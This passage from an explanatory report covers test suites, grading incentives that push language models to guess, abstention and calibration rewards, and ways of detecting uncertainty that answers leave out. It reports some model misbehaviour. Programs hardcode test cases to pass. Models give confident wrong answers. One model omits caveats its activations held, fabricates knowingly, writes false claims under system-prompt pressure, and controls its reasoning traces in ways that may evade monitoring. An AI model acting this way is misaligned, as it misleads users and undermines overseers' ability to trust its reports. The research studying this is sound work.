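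Retrying until a program passes doesn't make the accepted program more likely to be right. The suite rejects an attempt with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − f), so the chance that the first accepted program comes on attempt k and is right is r^(k−1) × p. Summing over all k gives p / (1 − r), the formula above. At p = 0.05, the solver needs about seven attempts on average to get a program accepted, and that program has only a 34% chance of being right.

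When tasks differ in difficulty, a program accepted after many failures is even less reliable, because the tasks that take many attempts are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, which they say is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and a wrong program passes the tests 25% of the time. By these figures, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 62% on the fifth.

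Stroebl and colleagues also sampled repeatedly from older models and found that several weak ones could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples they drew. When accepting a wrong program was penalized four times as heavily as accepting a right one was rewarded, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. If the penalty is high enough, it is better not to use the solver's programs at all.

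### What extra tests can show

A failed test proves that a program is wrong if the test itself is correct, but passing tests is weaker evidence that the program is right. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 97% chance of passing three randomly chosen tests and a 35% chance of passing 105. It takes about 300 tests to bring that chance down to 5%. Well-chosen tests can do better than random ones. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), coding agents exposed faulty programs that had passed the official tests of AtCoder, a programming-contest site.

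New tests can be wrong too. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests also failed on the correct fix. In a run without a check for this, an LLM judge declared seven of eight vulnerable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Developers have to run each new test to confirm that it passes on the correct fix and fails on the wrong patch. This check works only if the reference solution is right, and in the capital-letters exercise it was not.

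Faulty tests also make it hard to tell whether the patches a stricter suite rejects are actually wrong. The strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches that the original SWE-bench Verified tests had accepted, and lowered the top agent's success rate from 78.8% to 62.2%. *SWE-ABS* calls the rejected patches wrong, but Zhang's audit shows how much such a count can fall once someone checks the tests. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken, with some tests accepting incomplete fixes and others rejecting correct ones.

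Wrong programs can still pass the tests after a benchmark is repaired. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, but Rajan still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One program was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Tests with new queries would expose this.

Extra tests cannot show whether a program is wrong when the task doesn't define the correct output. One MBPP exercise is to check whether the brackets in an expression are balanced, but its description doesn't specify what to return for an empty expression. Of the 81 suspect programs for this exercise in Zhang's audit, 60 failed only the test for that case.

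## Why a solver guesses instead of admitting doubt

A test suite gives a solver no credit for admitting that it can't write a program, and none for a wrong program either. Most answer keys work the same way. An unsure solver therefore loses nothing by submitting its best guess as if it were certain.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that *hallucinations*, which are plausible false statements, persist because of grading that gives no credit for admitting doubt. If a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and an *abstention*, such as "I don't know", score 0, then a solver whose answer is right with probability p scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

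"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses LLM judges who score replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors, so an abstention may score lower than a partly false answer. Developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so the grading can favour guessing even when nobody uses it as a training reward.

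In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They gave each model the questions once as written and once with a note that abstaining would earn no points.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
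| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini is more accurate once both models guess, so its lower accuracy without instructions came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

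Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce false statements. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the text in a large collection. The researchers compare producing true statements with a task that looks easier, labelling statements as valid or invalid. Any language model can do this labelling by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high enough probability. They prove that if a model is well calibrated and false statements far outnumber true ones, its rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of labelling errors. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't label them reliably unless the training text repeats them. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This result covers models straight after pretraining. Later training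 can teach a model to abstain, which is why OpenAI calls hallucinations avoidable in its summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*.

### Announcing the price of a mistake

To remove the incentive to guess, Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer still scores 1 and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). A solver that is right with probability p then expects

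p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A solver that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and does better to abstain. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, familiar from school exams. The new part of the proposal is to tell the solver the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a solver can lose points simply because it was more or less cautious than the examiner wanted.

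Kalai and colleagues tested the effect on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. When the questions included a stated penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, it raised every model's average score by 0.03 to 0.12. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that makes the model more reliable.

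However, announcing a penalty doesn't ensure that a solver responds to it sensibly. The four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

The remedy also depends on the verifier recognising wrong answers. If the verifier accepts a share f of them, the solver gains by answering whenever its chance of being accepted, p + (1 − p)f, exceeds t. With f = 0.4, a solver that is only 60% sure has a 76% chance of being accepted, so it gains by guessing even at t = 0.75. Learning to write more persuasive wrong answers raises f, which gives the solver more reason to guess.

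### Do raters prefer confident answers?

Training on human preferences may further encourage a solver to guess. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones when the solver sounds sure, but only 50% of admissions of ignorance. The solver then gets the most approval by always sounding sure, because raters approve even confident wrong answers more often than "I don't know".

The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. In OpenAI charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards. The charts don't show whether raters' preferences caused the change. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also cites a study in which the confidence that RLHF models stated in words was better calibrated than their probabilities.

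*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared RLHF with other methods on two small models and four sets of factual questions. When answering from memory, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on about 15% of questions before RLHF and 22% after it. With retrieved documents, its abstention rate fell from 8.2% to 7.5%. Qwen2.5-7B abstained slightly less after RLHF in both conditions. RLHF did not consistently reduce abstention in these tests, though the results depend on the preference data used. Developers can also choose preference data that encourage abstention. *KARL* (2026) describes earlier work that trained models on pairs of replies in which the abstention ranked above the hallucination.

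Raters' preference for confident answers is therefore a plausible cause of guessing, but these studies don't isolate its effect. The evidence that right-or-wrong grading causes guessing is stronger, because experimenters have changed the grading and measured how often models then declined to answer.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained the same models with two reward schemes that differ only in how they score abstention. Both schemes give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For an abstention, the binary scheme gives −1 and the ternary scheme gives 0. The table shows averages over the four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents.

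| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The binary reward practically eliminated abstention. The ternary reward lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points compared with the binary reward. When the model had no documents to consult, binary training raised its accuracy from 32.1% to 36.7%, but also its share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) is named for this kind of side effect, and *KARL* likewise describes ordinary RLVR as making models more confident and less likely to abstain.

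The difference arises because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose six of eight attempts at a question are wrong and the other two are abstentions. Under the binary reward, all eight earn −1, and the solver learns nothing from the group. Under the ternary reward, each abstention gets a training score of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, so the solver learns to abstain on questions like this. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, the group's average is above 0, and abstaining gets a negative score.

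The method can also make the solver abstain too often. If the solver abstains on all eight attempts, the rewards are equal and don't move it back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) proposes a fix for collapses in this type of training. A solver in the coding experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also ended up abstaining almost every time.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The ternary reward sets a 50% confidence threshold for answering, because the expected reward from answering is zero when the solver is equally likely to gain or lose a point. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises such fixed penalties because they can't adapt to users who want more or less caution. The solver can instead state its confidence and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer.

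Damani and colleagues train a solver to do this by rewarding both correctness and accurate confidence. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the solver's stated confidence. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out at

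p² − (q − p)²

If a solver has probability p of being right and reports confidence q, misstating its confidence lowers its average score by (q − p)², so it does best by reporting p. Its average score is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, a solver averages 0.36 if it reports 60% and only 0.20 if it claims certainty.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a solver could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers and reporting 0% confidence. The choice of penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty instead, a solver that honestly reported a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19, which is worse than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

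Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the solver would often have good reason for doubt. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
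|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the solver was trained on correctness alone, its calibration error was equal to its share of wrong answers (37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere), as it would be if the solver claimed nearly 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and made the stated confidence far more informative. Prompting the correctness-only solver to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37% to 34%.

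A second experiment, on mathematics, gave similar results. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy, though accuracy on other subjects was 1.6 points lower than with correctness-only training. The solvers still tended to be overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

The Brier-based reward that Damani and colleagues use can be derived from the threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the solver abstains whenever its stated confidence is below the threshold t. They rescale the scores so that a wrong answer always loses 1 point, then average them over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This gives the Brier-based reward, so training on it prepares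 the solver for every threshold at once.

Wu and colleagues first tried announcing a random threshold with each training question. This failed in preliminary experiments with a model of 4 billion parameters. The threshold hardly changed how often the model abstained, and the model abstained too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. Training on stated confidence worked better. On difficult mathematics problems, abstaining according to stated confidence improved the model's ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Each figure measures improvement over the same model answering every question, so the small model may still make more mistakes than GPT-5. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* presents a newer method for training models to follow announced thresholds directly, so the earlier failure may be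 due to the training method rather than to the use of announced thresholds.

Good calibration alone doesn't prevent false answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a solver that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its answers could still mislead a user who ignores the reported confidence.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models give a wrong answer when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and abstains on 20, its rate is 50%, although only 20% of its replies are false.

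The website Live in the Future listed the rates of three leading models from spring 2026: 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models ran at different effort settings, so small gaps are hard to interpret.

The website gives all three models an accuracy of about 57%. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would then answer about 37 wrongly and abstain on 6, while Claude Opus 4.7 would answer about 15 wrongly and abstain on 28.

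The rate depends heavily on a model's instructions, so a low rate doesn't mean that the model knows more. The same formula applied to the SimpleQA results above gives GPT-5-mini a rate of 25% without instructions and 98% when told to guess. The rate also includes honest mistakes, and separating those from guesses requires measuring how uncertain the model was about each answer.

### Does rewarding abstention make models evasive?

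A model that declines to answer too often avoids errors but is useless. R-Tuning, one of the methods that Wei, Yang and colleagues tested for comparison, trains a model to reply "I don't know" to every question that it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. After this training, the model abstained on 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and got 2.4% right. It had solved 83.0% without the training. When trained with the ternary reward instead, the model solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

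R-Tuning trains the solver to imitate fixed examples of abstaining, whereas under the ternary reward the solver loses points by abstaining on questions it usually gets right. How cautious it becomes depends on r, the reward for abstaining. Answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values of r on CRAG, one of their four question sets.

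| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for admitting doubt from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to +0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best setting, but their main measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to setting the threshold at 50%. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, as it does at a threshold of t = 0.75, the solver trained with +0.5 would score highest. Whether that solver is evasive or suitably careful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

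Developers can check for evasiveness by making a solver answer the questions it would normally decline. Wu and colleagues require that, at threshold t, the solver would have answered less than a share t of those questions correctly. The SimpleQA figures allow a rough version of this test for GPT-5-mini. When told to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions but only 6 more correct ones, so at most thresholds nearly all of its abstentions were justified.

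If the reward for abstaining is the same for every question, it can still be too high for hard ones, and the solver may give up on them before it has learned to answer them. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts the reward for each question based on how often an earlier version of the solver got it right, and subtracts a penalty that changes during training.

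## Detecting doubt that an answer leaves out

A user who reads the answer "301" can't tell whether the solver would give the same number on a second attempt. To find hidden uncertainty, a verifier has to compare how confident the answer sounds with other evidence of the solver's confidence. It can do this without knowing whether the answer is right.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call a solver *faithful* if the doubt in its wording matches its own uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores this match. It splits a reply into assertions and gives each one a decisiveness, which is how sure the wording sounds, and a confidence, which is how sure the model is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is

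1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a reply states a politician's nationality and year of birth, both with a decisiveness of 1, but the model's confidence is 1 for the nationality and only 0.4 for the year. The gaps are 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3, so the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Needless hedging also lowers the score, so anyone looking for hidden uncertainty has to record whether decisiveness or confidence was higher.

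The solver's confidence is harder to measure than the decisiveness of its answer, which is fairly easy to judge from the text. Researchers have tried to infer confidence from past accuracy, repeated attempts, internal activations and reasoning traces.

### Calibration over many answers

To measure calibration, a tester needs a set of answers with stated confidences and an answer key. The tester groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. If a solver gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. If it gives another 100 at 60% confidence and 60 are right, that group's gap is zero. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, which is 10 points, or 0.10.

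Bad luck can't plausibly explain the first group. If each answer had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of 70 or fewer of 100 being right would be less than one in a million. With only ten answers, seven or fewer would be right about 7% of the time, so small samples provide little evidence.

Even with a large sample, we can't be certain about any one answer. The solver stated 90% confidence in the 70 right answers and the 30 wrong ones. Changing every label to 70% would make the group perfectly calibrated but wouldn't identify any of the errors. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy also doesn't show that the solver hid any doubt, since it may have made the same mistakes on every attempt.

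AUROC measures *discrimination*, which is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. Damani and colleagues compared ways of measuring confidence on HotpotQA and six other question sets, and found that calibration and discrimination can differ widely. The first four rows of the table are for the solver they trained only for correctness.

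| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| the solver's stated confidence | 0.37 | 50% | 50% |
| probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 72% | 60% |
| linear probe on the solver's activations | 0.10 | 55% | 53% |
| second model trained to predict correctness | 0.07 | 66% | 58% |
| stated confidence after training with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 69% | 68% |

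The probe has a far lower calibration error than the token probabilities, but it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities separate them better than any other method on HotpotQA.

Even fairly good discrimination between right and wrong answers leaves many errors mixed in with the right ones. According to Yona and colleagues, published AUROC figures for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 70% and 85%. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 71% and an error rate of 25%. To bring the error rate down to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, it would give about 36 right and 2 wrong, and withhold 39 right ones. At an AUROC of 85%, it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers, and that share drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 95% or more.

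System cards, which are laboratories' reports on new models, often give scores that combine knowledge with caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A model could score 0.57 with 57% right and 43% abstentions, or with 78% right, 21% wrong and 1% abstentions. The card's breakdown by type of answer is more useful because it shows that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor and gave more right and more wrong answers.

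The card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, uses the term more loosely. In a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because the model overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were. That is a judgement about the model's research advice, not a comparison of stated probabilities with outcomes.

### Agreement among repeated attempts

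Repeated attempts show how confident the solver is in a single answer, without needing an answer key. The solver answers the same question several times from scratch, with some randomness in its choice of words. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "in 1874" and "the year was 1874" count as one answer. If six out of ten attempts give 1874, three give 1878 and one gives 1881, the solver's confidence in 1874 is about 60%. If it then replies "1874" without hedging, the hidden uncertainty is 0.4, the gap between its decisiveness of 1 and its confidence of 0.6.

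*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, condenses the whole spread into one number. With p as the share of attempts in each group, it is

−Σ p × log p

The semantic entropy in the example is 0.90, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten attempts had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. Yona and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79% across 30 combinations of model and task.

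Later work checks whether an answer's wording reflects how much sampled answers vary. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines a model's confidence in an assertion as the share of fresh responses that don't contradict it, and fine-tunes a model on answers whose hedges match that share. A longer reply can then state some claims firmly and hedge others.

Averaging the faithfulness score over many replies can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a solver always sounds certain, but its confidence is 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.4 on the other 10. Its average score is about 0.90, even though it leaves out a lot of doubt on those 10. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) therefore uses a measure that conditions on confidence, averaging the score within each confidence level first and then across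 levels. In this example, that lowers the score to about 0.68. Yona and colleagues cite earlier work with this kind of measure, which found that leading models were far from faithful and usually sounded confident whether or not their confidence was high.

Agreement can also mislead, because ten attempts can all repeat the same mistake. Training after pretraining often makes a model give its most likely answer more often, so its attempts may agree more even if they are no more accurate. Attempts can also disagree because the question is ambiguous, in which case the solver should ask what the user meant instead of expressing doubt about a fact.

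Reasoning before answering can also make a model's hallucinations harder to detect from the entropy of the answer's tokens. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions about images, one of which writes a reasoning trace first. Entropy detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 89.9% in the version without a trace and 49.2%, no better than chance, in the version with one.

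A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before it finishes its trace, so the answer's tokens are nearly certain whether the trace was right or wrong. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model answered the same question over several rounds with its earlier reasoning and answers still in its context. After a single round, the probability of the answer's tokens rose almost to certainty. The study also found that final confidence tended to be higher when the trace mentioned the predicted answer more often, even when that answer was wrong.

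The effect isn't always this severe. The solver that Damani and colleagues trained also reasoned before answering, and its token probabilities were far too high, but they still ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time on HotpotQA. Testers measuring a reasoning model's doubt should still have it write a new trace for every attempt, because resampling only the last line mostly measures how strongly the existing trace supports its conclusion.

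### Reading confidence from activations

A probe can estimate confidence from a single attempt, but it needs access to the model's internal activations and labelled examples for training. The linear probe in the table takes the numbers that the solver's final layer produces for the question and answer, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues trained it on answers marked right or wrong, so its output estimates the chance that an answer is right.

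The probe's AUROC fell from 55% to 53% on other question sets. A second language model trained for the same purpose did better, but its AUROC also fell outside the original set, from 66% to 58%. These figures come from one small solver and one simple probe, and other probes may do better. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried on solvers trained with RLHF also failed, although its original task was to detect deliberately planted flaws.

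Researchers disagree about why probes for truthfulness often fail on new kinds of questions. Yona and colleagues conclude from these failures, and from some factual errors that models make with high internal confidence, that a model's activations often lack the information needed to separate truth from error. Others think that models do represent the truth and that better probes will find it. A failed probe can't settle this, since the information may be there in a form that the probe can't read.

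Hidden uncertainty is easier to detect than whether an answer is true. A probe could be trained to predict how often the solver would repeat its answer, using labels from repeated attempts instead of an answer key. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that learning to express doubt requires a model to detect its own confidence, which its weights determine, but not whether that confidence is justified.

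Anthropic used a more elaborate tool on Mythos 5.1, a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an activation into a description in ordinary words. A Claude model with this tool searched transcripts for places where the descriptions differed from the text or went beyond it, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In one pattern, Mythos 5.1 left out a caveat that its activations represented as important. In another, it made something up while its activations represented the material as fabricated.

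These are the most direct signs so far that a deployed model's answer can omit doubt that its activations contain. But monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic gives no rate for either pattern, so the findings don't show how common they are in ordinary use. The descriptions can also be wrong, since a trained model produces them.

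### Comparing the trace with the answer

A verifier that can read the solver's reasoning trace can look for doubts that the final answer leaves out. It marks each expression of doubt in the trace and checks whether the answer includes it.

Models hedge in different ways, so searching for "maybe" isn't enough to find their doubts. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) prompts several language models, five times each, for words associated with uncertainty and words associated with checking. It keeps the words that appear in most of a model's runs and in most models, then uses unlabelled traces to add expressions typical of the solver. It scores uncertainty from a single attempt by comparing how much hedging and how much checking the trace contains.

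Counting checks matters because a solver may resolve many of its doubts before it answers. A solver working on the earlier divisibility problem might write "301 might be divisible by 7" and then confirm that 7 × 43 = 301. It can then leave that doubt out of its answer. But if it writes "I'm not sure 301 is the smallest, but I'll go with it", leaving out the doubt misleads the user. The labelling rules in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) make a related distinction. A judge model marks where a trace commits to an answer, and it ignores a value mentioned only as a possibility unless the trace adopts it in the same sentence. Sentences that express doubt about a value and still adopt it are a good place to look for hidden uncertainty.

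*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty at successive points in its reasoning trace. It reports that the pattern of these measurements strongly predicts whether the final answer to a mathematical or logical problem is right. The measurements can reveal doubt that the model doesn't state in the trace.

*TrAC* (2026) tests whether the trace supports the answer. It takes the finished trace, adds a phrase that introduces the final answer, and has the model complete it. In an illustrative example, the trace ends with "x − 2 = 8" and the solver returns 8, but when prompted again after the trace, the model gives 10, the correct value of x. A trained classifier combines this disagreement with the uncertainty of the original tokens to estimate whether the returned answer is correct. The method is good at catching answers that don't follow from the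 reasoning, but it will pass a wrong answer that the trace confidently supports.

Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 compares traces with answers on a larger scale, with about 4,100 investigations per model. One of its measures, "unfaithful thinking", covers anything in the trace that would surprise someone in an important way if they had seen only the reply. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on it than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. The measure covers much more than omitted doubts, so it is only a rough indicator of hidden uncertainty.

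All these comparisons can miss doubt that is left out of both the answer and the trace. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its traces contain, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Training that penalises what a trace contains can also remove signs of doubt from it.

### Separating dishonesty from error

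Comparing what a model claims under pressure with what it believes, as the MASK benchmark described earlier does, makes it possible to separate lies from mistakes. An answer key isn't enough for this because it marks both as wrong.

On 904 MASK prompts, Mythos 5.1 was honest less often than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes this to system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model in advance. The model was more likely to write false claims, for example that the moon landing was faked, when such instructions steered it. Its trace identified the claim as false but described the response as "low-harm".

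In these cases, the trace contradicts the answer, which is easier to catch than an omitted "probably". But MASK excludes omissions and tests models only under pressure, so a good score doesn't show that a model volunteers its doubts when it isn't under pressure.

### What readers can tell

Most users see none of this evidence and have to judge the solver's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much users miss. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

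The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability it gave to "true". The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones when people saw the model's ordinary explanations.

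| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78.1% | 59.2% |

The models produced a useful signal of doubt, but most of it never reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers picked these questions to cover low and high model confidence about equally, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The same level of trust would be less of an overestimate on easier questions.

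Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging answers. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Confidence rose with each increase in length. The AUROC of readers' estimates was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference between the two.

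Readers lowered their estimates when they saw "I am not sure" and raised them when they saw "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a new analysis of existing data, it shows what matched wording could achieve but doesn't test a system that produces it.

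Matched wording did not help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers, and they agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning can prompt such readers to check another source, but the experiment did not give them one.

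In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of rewriting a model's justifications. Expressing calibrated confidence did not help raters, in this case language models, to tell right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, it did help to compare the solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrite it to expose the inconsistencies. A rater can check a specific inconsistency but not a phrase like "I'm fairly sure".

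They also ran a small study with 19 undergraduates, who judged answers to competition problems correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. But the justifications didn't help these students, even though they could solve many of the problems themselves, unlike the participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

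### Answers that look alike

Suppose several solvers face the question of when a village's railway station opened, and the right year is 1874.

| Solver | Ten attempts | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| has learned the fact | 1874 every time | "1874" |
| guesses and is lucky | ten different years, one of them 1874 | "1874" |
| holds a firm false belief | 1847 every time | "1847" |
| hedges everything | 1874 every time | "Perhaps 1874" |

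A correct answer that the solver guessed reads exactly like one it knew, and both match the answer key. Asking the solver the same question several times easily separates them. Probing its activations or reading its written reasoning might also work, if either reflects the guessing.

None of these checks can catch a false belief that the solver holds firmly. The solver's attempts agree, its trace may contain no hesitation, and its confident tone matches its actual confidence. Yona and colleagues argue that only more knowledge can reduce such honest mistakes. They cite work that trained models to confess intentional violations of safety rules, in which confessing did not carry over to hallucinations. They interpret this as showing that a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent as one. A user can catch this kind of error only with outside evidence, such as an old timetable.

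A solver that hedges everything never sounds too sure, but it says "perhaps" both about facts it has learned and about years it has made up. It can still do well on a faithfulness score. If its wording always has a decisiveness of 0.5 and its confidence values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. A solver that always sounds certain would score only 0.5 on the same questions, although neither solver's wording helps the user decide which answers to check.

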